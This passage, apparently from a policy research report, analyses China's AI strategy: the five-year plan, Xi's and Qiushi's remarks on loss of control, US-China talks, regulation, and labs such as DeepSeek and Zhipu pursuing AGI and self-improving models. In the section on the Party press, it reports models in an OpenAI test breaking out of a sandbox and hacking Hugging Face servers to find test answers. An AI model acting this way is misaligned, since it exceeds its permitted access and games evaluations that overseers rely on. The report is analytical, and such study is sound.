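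### What would be stronger evidence

The clause on general AI has no budget, responsible body or deadline, all of which an AGI programme would probably include. The leadership is more specific elsewhere in the plan, where it orders 500,000 base stations for an advanced form of 5G. A follow-on plan for the information and communications industry, from September 2026, requires that by 2030 large new data centres draw less than 1.2 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computing equipment, down from 1.25 now. An equivalent goal for general AI might reserve a stock of chips for a named laboratory and set a date for its system to pass a particular test.

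Local governments have since begun to issue more detailed plans. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government issued its AI plan on 31 July. The plan's main targets for 2030 are a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan and an adoption rate above 90 per cent, neither of which measures progress towards general AI.

China could run a national programme on general AI under another name or without announcing it. In the five-year plan, the leadership also calls for an early start on major national science projects aimed at 2035, but does not list them in that passage. If general AI became one of those projects, with funding and a lead institution, that would be much stronger evidence of intent than the clause.

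## What Chinese leaders say about AI risk and human control

In 2026 Chinese leaders and Party publications began to speak more directly about people losing control of AI. Xi raised the subject in Shanghai in July, and in November the Party's main journal published a warning about human survival. Neither text contains a call for Chinese developers to slow down, and China's binding rules still deal mostly with content, data and fraud.

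### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi opened the World AI Conference, China's largest annual AI event, on 17 July. According to Xinhua, 29 countries had signed an agreement the day before to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. Xi spoke about global governance, so he was addressing foreign governments at least as much as Chinese officials.

He began with questions, among them how people should live with machines that "begin to think". He then made four points, which the official English version calls observations:

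1. Countries should encourage open source and sharing, and use AI throughout the economy.
2. They should take the risks seriously and keep AI "always under human control".
3. AI should not erode the diversity of the world's civilisations.
4. The United Nations should have an important role in governing AI, and countries should help the Global South to build capacity.

Under the second point, Xi calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He listed the same measures in April 2025, when he spoke of unprecedented risks. China had also used the phrase about human control before, in the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi launched in 2023.

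In the strongest line, near the end of the full Chinese text, Xi says that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly countries must improve "measures to prevent loss of control" (防范失控的措施). Xinhua's official English summary, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), covers only the four points and omits this line.

Xi does not define loss of control. The Chinese word, 失控, could describe an AI system that resists its operators, but people also use it for rumours or prices that get out of control. State media explained the speech in mild terms. A Xinhua commentary on the second point introduced the risks as problems of ethics, data security and regulation. A commentator on Qiushi's website listed biased algorithms, misuse of data and "information cocoons", in which people see only what they already like.

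In the same paragraph where he discusses human control, Xi calls on countries to oppose "overstretching" (泛化) the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He doesn't name anyone, but the November article in Qiushi criticizes "unilateral export controls" in similar language, so he is clearly referring to American chip policy.

Beijing also uses security to justify restrictions on AI hardware. For example, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 chip. Chinese officials could fairly defend this as retaliation, since Washington restricted the trade first, but it would still be hard to reconcile with the general principle that Xi put to the conference.

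### A rogue test and the Party press

Party publications differed that summer on how much to worry about AI. In June, *Red Flag Manuscript* (2026), a theory journal that appears on Qiushi's website, published an essay by Yang Jianlei describing AI as a tool of production without consciousness or values of its own. Yang called the panic about machines replacing people a "fog" that could lead to strategic misjudgement.

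On 24 July, a writer using the name Zhong Yan took a more worried view on Qiushi's website, in response to a security test at OpenAI. Researchers had relaxed the safety limits on two models to find out how well they could carry out cyberattacks, but had blocked their direct access to the internet. The models exploited a flaw to get online, inferred that the model-sharing site Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong compared them to a student who climbs out of the exam room to search the teacher's desk for the answers.

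Zhong explains to Chinese readers why a system does not need bad intentions to be dangerous. A capable system with one goal and many tools may remove whatever stands in its way, and hundreds of small steps can add up to an outcome its designers never imagined. Checking that each of a model's responses is harmless would not prevent this. Zhong's argument would hold even if Yang is right that AI has no consciousness.

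Zhong also reports Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that people lose control of AI completely, along with the doubts of Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta. Zhong sides with those who consider the risk real. But part of the commentary is political, as Zhong blames the incident on the American preference for letting the market lead and criticises the European Union for regulating so strictly that it holds back innovation.

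### The Qiushi article on human survival

The November warning appeared in *How to Respond to the Real-World Challenges of Global AI Governance*, an article in *Qiushi*'s 22nd issue of 2026, dated 16 November. The article is signed Qing Yuan (青原), with no affiliation. The name may be a pseudonym for a group of writers, but this is unconfirmed. *Qiushi* publishes some commentaries under pen names. One in July, on keeping technology a tool of humans, was signed "Wen Ping", which Sinocism identifies as a pen name.

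Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warns that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and there could even be major risks that "threaten human survival". The warning takes up one sentence at the end of a passage on cross-border dangers, including faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and weapons that choose their own targets. Qing Yuan introduces the loss of control as more alarming than any of these.

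*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of reactions on the web forum LessWrong, reports that some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 in the looser sense of an "intelligence burst". The usual Chinese term for the technical idea, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, is 智能爆炸. But Qing Yuan also writes that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution, which fits the technical meaning. The rest of the warning is just as serious under either translation.

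The proposals are much less dramatic than the diagnosis. Qing Yuan makes four main ones:

- Countries should develop and share tools that detect risks, trace software flaws and identify deepfakes, so that regulators can keep up.
- Each country should choose its own style of regulation and leave companies room to experiment, within safety "red lines" that nobody may cross.
- Richer countries should help developing ones with computing power, training and simple applications.
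- Governments that distrust one another should start with "low-sensitivity" subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief.

Qing Yuan does not say what the red lines are. The fourth proposal also fits badly with the warning, because cooperation on the gravest danger would have to wait until governments had built trust elsewhere. Qing Yuan calls for long-term dialogue on limiting autonomous weapons, but mentions joint risk assessment only as a field where great-power rivalry has blocked progress. Cooperating on storm forecasts may improve relations, but it would teach officials little about checking another country's frontier models. Qing Yuan also complains that negotiating a single international standard can take years, which makes a slow start harder to defend.

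It is unclear how far this article represents the leadership's views. The Central Committee publishes *Qiushi*, so its editors are unlikely to print a claim about human survival that they expect Xi to reject. Qing Yuan also builds the proposals around Xi's July speech and quotes it at length. But Xi did not mention human survival or an intelligence explosion in that speech, and an article by an unidentified writer does not bind any ministry. The article is best understood as expressing a view that the leadership allows officials to read and repeat.

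On 27 November, Qiushi's website republished the first part of the article as a separate piece, with the sentence on human survival unchanged. The piece linked to the full article for the proposals.

### From the White House to Shenzhen

Three days after the article came out, Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen for their third summit of the year. At the first, in Beijing in May, they had agreed to start government talks on AI, according to CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the first round had taken place by late September, even though Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. When the two leaders met at the White House that week, Xi was the one asking for safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

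The two governments described the results of these meetings differently.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks (September) | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Emergency contact (September) | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Outcome in Shenzhen (November) | "Joint guardrails"; people stay involved in military decisions | A short record that adds little detail |

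The September wording comes from the two governments' statements, quoted side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews. Trump had proposed "super intelligence" as a new name for AI because he disliked the old one, not as a term for machines far beyond human ability. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government kept writing "AI".

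Trump said after the Shenzhen summit that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence, with strong interest on both sides, but had not gone into what it meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They may have been talking about AI that surpasses people or about AI in general, so the remark is poor evidence that Xi shares the concerns of Western researchers who use the word in the first sense.

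Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference the next day. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, jacquesthibs reports, added that both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version sounds broader, but the Chinese record is not detailed enough to show whether Beijing accepted anything new.

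Chinese readouts of summits are often brief, so the short record does not mean that Trump invented the agreement. Beijing may also have wanted to avoid committing in writing to an undefined phrase. The summit covered other business too, including about $60 billion in tariff cuts, and Washington had tightened its chip restrictions just before the leaders met. The clearest commitments so far, from September, are to keep talking and to set up a channel for incidents.

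### "Coordinating development and security"

The official formula for balancing AI's benefits and dangers is 统筹发展和安全, "coordinate development and security". Xi used a close variant in Shanghai, saying that China gives development and security equal weight. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run fast and steadily. Two days later, the commentator on Qiushi's website wrote that stability without speed is stagnation, and speed without stability is recklessness.

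The formula rules out both putting off safety until the technology matures and stopping development until it is safe, but it does not settle the difficult cases in between. If a laboratory wanted to release a model next week and its testers asked for two more months, officials could follow the formula and still disagree, with some citing development to support the release and others citing security to support the delay.

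Its defenders argue that the conflict is smaller than it looks. They say that companies invest more easily when clear rules let them know what they may do, and that customers are more willing to use products they trust. This is often true of hospital software or driverless cars, but less so of a race between laboratories, where a company that delays bears the disadvantage alone while everyone benefits from its caution.

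The word 安全 adds to the ambiguity because it means both safety and security. It appears in the Chinese terms for "AI safety", "national security" and "political security". When the State Council told officials on 16 October to hold the "安全 bottom line" in AI, they could apply the order to a faulty medical model, a leak of state data or a chatbot that criticises the Party. In his second point in Shanghai, Xi used the same word as he moved from controlling machines to opposing American export controls.

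English translators have to choose between "AI safety," which makes a Chinese document sound closer to the concerns of Western researchers, and "AI security," which makes it sound closer to policing. Readers can often tell from the surrounding examples which is more accurate, but in general slogans officials probably mean both.

### What the rules cover

China regulates AI more closely than the United States does, and its rules show which dangers officials have acted on.

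| Concern | Main rules or guidance | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Generative AI measures, 2023 | Providers take responsibility for output, and public services undergo security assessment and register with regulators |
| Deepfakes and fraud | "Deep synthesis" rules, 2023; labelling rules, 2025 | Consent for altering a person's face or voice, and labels on AI-made content |
| Personal data | Personal Information Protection Law, 2021 | A legal basis for collecting and using people's data |
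| Ethics | Trial measures on ethics review, April 2026 | Procedures for reviewing AI research and for supervising the reviews |
| Agents | Opinions on agents, May 2026 | Safety and reliability as a minimum condition for the industry's growth |

MIIT and nine other departments issued the ethics measures, the first Chinese rules specifically on ethics review for AI, according to Yicai. They cover which projects need review, who carries it out and what procedure to follow. Ethics review could catch a dangerous project before anyone builds it, which registering a finished chatbot cannot do. How well it works will depend largely on whether reviewers have the skill and independence to refuse a project their own institution wants.

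The guidance on agents is the most relevant to the OpenAI incident. Zhong recommends that developers set clear limits on what an agent may decide and do, keep records that let people trace its actions, and warn users of risks. Limits on permissions would help if they worked, but the OpenAI models broke through exactly this kind of barrier, so companies also need to test whether a model can get around its restrictions.

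Preparations for a more serious loss of control are at an earlier stage. In September 2025, Chinese standards experts added "preventing loss of control" to the principles of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding guidance for companies and standards bodies. According to a ChatGPT summary in *Preventing AI Doomsday? PRC AI Policy* (Cowhig, 2026), the May guidance on agents lists "loss of control during operation" as a danger, and a third version of the framework, which appeared on 14 September 2026, gives special attention to agents and robots. A chatbot's summary is weak evidence for these details, but they are consistent with the five-year plan's call for monitoring and emergency response.

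Another problem the summary raises is that Chinese companies report incidents to regulators much more than to the public. Officials might learn of a dangerous model quickly while foreign governments and most Chinese researchers hear nothing. The channel that Beijing and Washington agreed on in September could help if China uses it to report incidents at its own laboratories as well as to ask about American ones.

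China has no binding rule that would stop a developer from training or releasing a model because tests found that it might escape control. The framework asks companies to consider such dangers, and a regulator could probably use its existing powers to block a public release, but there is no published threshold that developers must not cross.

### Is concern rising at the top?

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan considers the November article the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The sequence of texts suggests that concern is growing. In January, People's Daily published a conversation with Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. Xi spoke of loss of control in July, Zhong described an actual case a week later, and Qing Yuan wrote about human survival in November.

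In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Sheehan gives a plausible reason for the change. He says Americans tend to fit each new development into a story about approaching AGI, while China's political leaders judge new evidence without that conclusion in mind. Leaders who think this way would pay little attention to theoretical warnings and more to an incident like a model breaking into a company's servers. But the timing is too close for Xi's speech to have been a reaction to that incident.

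Sceptics reply that the article may express only the journal's view and contains no new policy. The behaviour of other officials supports them. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, a Bloomberg column (Thorbecke, 2026), reports that in September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote an essay on the dangers of AI that did not mention human extinction. Chen worried most that deepfakes and influence operations could undermine social stability, and then about cyberattacks that steal personal data. Such attacks were a practical concern, because that month American researchers had shown how AI could help attackers breach WeChat, the app that much of China uses for messages and payments.

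Chen's essay is also good evidence for a related reading, that talk of control mainly serves the Party's interest in controlling information. A minister responsible for political security will naturally put political threats first. But this reading doesn't explain the survival warning very well, because officials already have strong powers over online content and don't need a story about machines with their own goals to justify using those powers.

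The diplomatic reading is stronger. The *Qiushi* article is about global governance, came out three days before a summit, attacks export controls and praises the new organisation in Shanghai. A frightening account of shared danger makes these arguments more persuasive and lets China present itself as the responsible power while blaming the United States for putting the market first.

But diplomacy does not fully explain the warning. *Qiushi*'s main readers are Chinese officials, and a message for Washington would have worked better in English. The editors also repeated the warning to the same readers after the summit. State media had already reported American fears to Chinese readers. On 10 September, Global Times reported that three researchers at the American company Anthropic thought out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig 2026, *US, PRC Press on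 AI Doomsday Warnings*).

Concern about losing control of AI has probably risen among the people who advise and write for the leadership, and Xi takes it seriously enough to mention it himself. There is much less evidence that he ranks it above political stability, economic growth or dependence on foreign chips. A binding test for dangerous abilities, or a public case in which regulators held back a Chinese model over concerns about control, would be far more convincing evidence of that than another article.

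### Beijing's answer to calls for a slower pace

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for frontier AI development to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. The American debate quickly turned to China. Thompson summarises a common argument that the United States can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't.

Xi's July speech, the State Council's October instructions and the *Qiushi* article contain no call for Chinese developers to slow down. Zhong comes closest, advising the world's leading AI companies to develop the technology "with a prudent attitude" and add guardrails to their models. In the same commentary, Zhong writes that the answer to risk is to speed up governance as AI develops, and "by no means" to refuse to develop and use it. Qing Yuan likewise wants better tools to help regulators catch up without holding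 back the technology.

Beijing first dismissed the alarm in Silicon Valley as "fearmongering", Thorbecke reports. Within two weeks, however, Xi was in Washington calling for human control, and the two governments agreed to continue their talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an agreement to hold a dialogue by November, not a promise to limit anything. In October the State Council again told officials to expand AI+, strengthen research on algorithms and supply more data.

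China has reasons to avoid a mutual slowdown. It has much less computing power than the United States, so an agreement that froze both sides would preserve the American lead. Officials could also suspect that Washington would keep tightening chip controls during a pause. Much of AI+ depends on models becoming cheaper and more reliable, so a broad limit on training could hurt factories and hospitals that have nothing to do with superintelligence.

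China also has reasons to be interested. A slowdown by the leading American laboratories would give Chinese ones time to catch up, and a narrow agreement covering only the most powerful training runs might restrict few Chinese companies at first, because few have the chips for them. Beijing has not publicly made either argument. Its record so far supports only part of Thompson's summary. China has not offered to slow down, but it has agreed to talk, and neither government has published a proposal specific enough for the other to accept or refuse.

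## Chinese companies that say they are pursuing AGI

In the 15th Five-Year Plan, China's leaders tell officials to explore paths to general AI but give far more space to using AI in factories, schools and government offices. The heads of several leading Chinese laboratories put AGI first. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that the company works only on AGI and that its products are a by-product of that work. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has called AGI his company's ultimate goal. Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, is raising money for a model that would learn in training environments that its predecessor built.

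Talk of pursuing AGI is less common in China than in the United States. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that focuses more on efficiency, adoption and physical products. But there are other exceptions. In early 2025 ChinaTalk quoted Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, who called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", and Yan Junjie of MiniMax, who compared the road to AGI to the Long March. Li Yanhong of Baidu disagreed, saying that the best AI was far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to get there.

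| Company | Stated aim | Money | Models and chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | AGI, with products as by-products | About 156 billion yuan raised in two rounds in 2026 | Open models up to V4.1; in May, computing power equal to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips |
| Alibaba | AGI as the "ultimate goal" | 118 billion yuan of capital spending from April to September 2026 | Qwen4-Max; its own Zhenwu chips |
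| Zhipu | "Fully self-training" models | About HK$75.5 billion raised since January 2026 | GLM-5.3; serves users on over 100,000 Chinese chips |
| Moonshot | AGI within its founder's ten-year horizon | Valued at $30 billion in June 2026 | Kimi models |

### DeepSeek

Liang keeps a low profile, so the best evidence of his aims is the transcript of an online investor meeting that lasted almost four hours. The transcript spread across the Chinese internet in July. Institutional investors in DeepSeek confirmed the date and contents to 李 and 温 (*7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, 2026). DeepSeek did not respond when 刘 (*梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*, 2026) asked for confirmation.

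Liang compares the route to AGI to a staircase:

1. chain of thought, in which a model reasons step by step before answering (the step for 2025);
2. agents (the step for 2026);
3. continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work instead of relying on one round of training;
4. models that develop their own successors;
5. embodied AI, in robots that can do housework or look after old people.

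DeepSeek spends little time on anything outside this sequence. Liang told investors that video generation and world models are not holding back AGI, and he gave low priority to agents for finance and medicine. Officials have different preferences. MIIT wants laboratories to explore world models now. The leadership has ordered new datasets for finance and health, and it encourages embodied AI, which Liang puts last.

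DeepSeek's pricing makes its talk of AGI more credible. The company charges enough to earn back the cost of its servers in about ten months, and Liang believes it could double the price without losing much demand. He also expects to keep publishing the company's strongest models, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026). Low prices and free models also win users and goodwill, but a company trying to maximise revenue would probably charge more.

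DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in June 2026, its first money from outside investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in around 20 billion yuan himself, which lets him keep steering the company, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Tencent invested about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The national AI fund contributed only 0.98 billion, or 2 per cent of the round.

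DeepSeek was raising a second round when the transcript leaked. It paused the round, reportedly because Liang was unhappy about the leak, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026). The company had been seeking at least 10 billion yuan but reportedly raised 105.5 billion, at a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. Liang's decision to put AGI ahead of profit evidently did not deter these investors.

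Money is no longer DeepSeek's main constraint. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng called resources, especially computing power, the only gap with the United States. He still believes in scaling, and said DeepSeek hasn't trained larger models because it lacks the chips. He considers the software for Chinese chips good enough and thinks the bottleneck is how many chips factories can produce, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026).

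### Alibaba

In early 2025, Wu set out Alibaba's goal of developing AGI, which he defined as a system able to perform more than 80 per cent of human capabilities. He argued that it would create the largest industry on earth because wages make up half of the world's GDP. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* reports that, in a speech on 22 September 2026, Wu predicted that machines would eventually do 99.9 per cent of all thinking, up from less than 3 per cent now, and that every specialised field could have millions of AI scientists and experts.

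If Wu is right, the ratio of machine thinking to human thinking would have to rise more than 30,000-fold, from about 0.03 to about 1,000. That goes well beyond his own definition of AGI and is closer to what others call superintelligence. He gave no date. He was unveiling a chip at a conference for cloud customers, and a company that sells computing power benefits when customers expect to need far more of it.

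Alibaba's capital spending was 67.8 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026 and 50.5 billion in the third, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). In six months it spent almost a third of the 380 billion yuan it had promised over three years. The spending has strained its finances. Profit fell 76 per cent in the second quarter, according to *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (TechNode, 2026), and free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion yuan in the third.

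Much of this money goes to serving ordinary cloud customers, including carmakers, banks and biotechnology companies, so total spending overstates Alibaba's commitment to AGI. A better measure is the third-quarter loss of 10.5 billion yuan at the division that combines its model laboratory with its Qwen apps, though that figure also includes the cost of answering chatbot users.

American companies spend much more. Brookings puts the planned AI spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion for the year, averaging about $40 billion per company each quarter. Alibaba spent about $7.5 billion in the third quarter. Tencent spent more that quarter, 65.1 billion yuan, and is also DeepSeek's largest outside investor. But Tencent sells games, advertising and cloud services, all of which use AI, so its spending is weak evidence of its view of AGI.

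Wu told investors in November that Alibaba was training its next Qwen model on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. This would be an important step towards self-reliance, since Chinese laboratories still train mostly on Nvidia chips. Alibaba has yet to release the model, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well it performs. T-Head's next chip, the Zhenwu V900, should enter mass production in early 2027 with three times the computing power of the current one. "Domestic computing power is developing faster than we expected," Wu said, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*.

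On the same call, Wu said Alibaba might cut its long-term target for computing capacity. In September he had promised to expand its data centres worldwide to more than 20 gigawatts by 2032. He cited changes in different regions' policies on computing power, three days after Washington tightened its rules on overseas data centres. He also said new export controls would affect the next year's products. He forecast cloud growth of 30 to 45 per cent, down from 53 per cent in the latest quarter.

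### Zhipu's plan for a model that trains itself

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and has since sold more shares twice. The second sale, in September, came with convertible bonds and was expected to bring in about HK$39.3 billion after costs. In its filing, the company explained what it means by "fully self-training": the next GLM model will train in environments that the previous one built. The plan has three parts, according to 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*:

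- models produce training data by competing with and checking one another, while people inspect samples;
- agents turn real work into new training tasks, try the tasks themselves and write the programs that check the answers;
- models improve the software that trains and runs them.

Together these would form a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one. Self-improvement will get less than the 60 per cent of the money that Chinese coverage often reports, because the same HK$23.5 billion also has to pay for the rest of the next model's development and for computing facilities.

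Zhipu has demonstrated an early version of the third part. On 17 September, co-founder Tang Jie described how the company moved a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, onto more than 100,000 Chinese chips in two weeks. An agent running on GLM-5.3 did much of the engineering, and the system eventually handled 3.2 times as many requests as at first, according to APPSO's *智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM*.

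The engineers had to give the agent better feedback before it could do this. An agent that learns only that speed has fallen by 20 per cent cannot work out which layer of the system is at fault or what to test next. Zhipu therefore built quick tests that checked whether each calculation was correct, where time was being lost, and which option worked best under which conditions. With these, the agent traced a growing error in long calculations to the way the system rounded numbers, and an open-source project accepted the fix. The agent also found a software lock that held up data transfers. Removing it cut the transfers' share of running time from more than 30 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

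Such work can speed up research indirectly. Suppose a laboratory has 100 chips and needs 60 of them to answer users' requests. If each chip can handle three times as many requests, the laboratory needs only 20 for this. That frees up 40 chips to train the next model, unless user demand grows enough to need them.

The result is good automated engineering, but it did not make the model more intelligent. Engineers would expect part of the gain when they first tune software for unfamiliar hardware. Tang wrote that Zhipu was "still far from" recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop" already existed. People still set the goals, built the tests and reviewed every high-risk change, according to AI普瑞斯's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026).

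Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that by November Tang was calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warning that it would create new risks for human oversight. Other Chinese developers have similar ambitions but have demonstrated less.

| Work on AI that improves AI | Developer | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tunes the software that runs a model | Zhipu | Demonstrated in September |
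| Models produce much of their successor's training data and tasks | Zhipu | Announced for the next GLM |
| A model learns continually, then helps to build the next one | DeepSeek | A goal; Liang says nobody has found a good method |
| "Self-evolution" of models | Xiaomi | Developers see a path, according to their lead, Luo Fuli |

Luo made that remark in March at the Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed technology event in Beijing, and predicted that self-evolution would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that many policymakers were in the audience. They heard about the idea from a leading developer only days after the legislature approved the five-year plan.

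### How far behind the American models

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models differ because some measure it in test scores and others in time. Stanford's April 2026 report found that the performance gap had largely closed. Brookings likewise judges that DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on difficult reasoning and agent tasks. V3.2 came out in December 2025, about four months after GPT-5, which would make the lag on those tasks only a few months.

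A month after the Stanford report, Liang gave a much less flattering estimate. He put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the United States, according to 凤凰网科技, and hoped to cut the gap to six months or even three while using a fraction of the computing power. The summary lists the 12-to-18-month figure under computing power, so Liang could have meant chips, but the target makes more sense for models than for chips.

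Both estimates can be right. On a test where the best models score close to the maximum, a model a year behind may score only two or three points lower, yet it may fail at a new kind of task that the best models have only recently become able to do. Some Chinese companies may also have narrowed the gap by distillation, training one model on the output of another. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale. Brookings thinks distillation explains only part of their progress, because the laboratories have also published real innovations.

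Liang was asking investors for money to buy chips, which gave him a reason to emphasise the gap. But he also knows what his laboratory cannot yet do, so a lag of about a year is a reasonable estimate for the spring of 2026, with a smaller lag on standard tests. That estimate is less certain now because Anthropic released its powerful Mythos model to the public in June, and Alibaba and DeepSeek both released new models in September.

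### What the state gives and withholds

Chips are the state's strongest means of influence, because officials reportedly limit how many H200s DeepSeek and Alibaba can import. In May, 10,000 H200s would have increased DeepSeek's computing power by about half. Liang considers computing power the one thing DeepSeek lacks, so for him the import policy is a direct obstacle to AGI.

Registration affects releases more than research, because a laboratory can keep training its next model while it waits for approval. Baidu showed a test version of its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for rules and a licence before offering it to everyone. ChinaTalk reports that approval still took some companies several months in early 2025. Public contracts affect engineering choices more than registration does, since they in effect require developers such as Zhipu to make their models work on Chinese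 chips.

Meetings with leaders bring prestige but have not obviously changed policy. Liang met Li Qiang and Xi in early 2025, soon after R1 made DeepSeek famous. ChinaTalk notes that hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD had the best seats at the meeting with Xi. Liang's meeting with Li was supposedly about the government work report. In the report that followed, the government promised to support AI+ and the wide use of large models, but not AGI.

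The state has also taken some control over DeepSeek's people and money. The reported screening of investors and surrender of passports protect a valuable company from foreign influence, but they could make it harder to hire researchers who want to travel. The company will again need regulators' approval for its planned Shanghai listing, and it could apply to list as early as the end of 2026 (林, 2026, *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*).

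Officials and laboratories agree most about open models. The State Council wants Chinese open-source projects to gain influence abroad, and Brookings reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face. Liang has his own reasons for publishing models, including that his staff take pride in them and that he believes no company could keep the profits of AGI to itself. Regardless of his motives, hospitals that download DeepSeek's free models help carry out AI+.

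### Zhu Songchun's institute

The state also pays for research on general AI outside these companies. The best-known centre for this research is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose director, Zhu Songchun, does not expect larger language models to lead to AGI. He prefers systems that learn from small amounts of data, understand cause and effect, and act on their own values. This approach suits a country short of chips, but it has produced nothing as widely used as DeepSeek's models.

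Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong had all announced programmes for general AI by early 2025, including work on causal reasoning and brain-inspired systems. The funding was often small. ChinaTalk describes an MIIT funding round that included general AI alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, in which projects aimed for data centres of 1,024 chips, about a twentieth of the computing power DeepSeek had in 2026.

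In October 2026 Zhu, who heads a state-backed AGI institute, hosted an episode of a People's Daily programme about AI+. According to People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026), he praised an assistant that answers residents' requests in Chongqing, a model that adjusts equipment at an asphalt factory, and a weather-warning system for developing countries. None of these needs AGI. Perhaps the editors saw no conflict between Zhu's research and AI+, or perhaps scientists who depend on public money have to show support for the national priority.

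### Tolerance or quiet support?

The state may tolerate an ambition it does not share. Laboratories pursuing AGI also produce cheap models for factories and offices, so officials have little reason to object to the founders' motives. Alternatively, the leadership may want AGI but leave the work to private companies and support them quietly. That would be a sensible way to compete without alarming Washington or risking public money on a single design.

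DeepSeek's second funding round is the best evidence of quiet support. State-owned China Mobile contributed about 7.7 per cent, or roughly 8 billion yuan, eight times what the national AI fund had invested in June. An entity under state-backed Citic Securities contributed a similar amount, and China Telecom also invested. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* describes some of the investors as among the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. They invested after the transcript was made public, so they knew that Liang wanted AGI and was in no hurry to make money.

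The telecom companies may have invested in DeepSeek for ordinary commercial reasons, since they sell computing power and would like it as a customer or partner. The appliance maker Midea and the carmaker Geely joined the same round, presumably more for DeepSeek's useful products than for AGI. China Mobile's stake is only about 1.3 per cent, too little to direct DeepSeek's research.

The chip policy is stronger evidence on the other side. If the leadership secretly shared Liang's goal and wanted to reach it soon, the simplest way to help would be to let his company import more H200s. Instead, officials have prioritized the growth of Chinese chipmakers. A government that expected AGI in 15 years could do the same, so the policy is evidence against urgency more than against interest in AGI.

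The state is probably backing DeepSeek as a national champion while tolerating its founder's main aim. However, state support has grown since June, and it may become easier to judge if the company goes ahead with the Shanghai listing. DeepSeek would then have to publish a prospectus explaining who owns it and how it plans to spend the money it raises.

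## The Western debate: is China racing to AGI?

Western researchers who disagree about whether China is racing to AGI often mean different things by "racing". Some count any serious state support for general AI as racing. Others use the word only when a government expects AGI soon and values being first to reach it above its other aims. This stricter definition has four parts, which researchers can check separately.

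| Part of racing | What would show it | China's record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The state names AGI as a goal | A target, a deadline or a responsible body | An instruction to "explore" paths to general AI, with none of these |
| Leaders believe that being first is decisive | Statements that whoever reaches AGI first gains a lasting advantage | Xi wants an advantage in AI as a whole; his main speeches do not tie it to AGI |
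| The state concentrates resources on AGI | Money and chips moved from other uses to a few laboratories | Spending spread over chips, robots and industry; limits on imports of good training chips |
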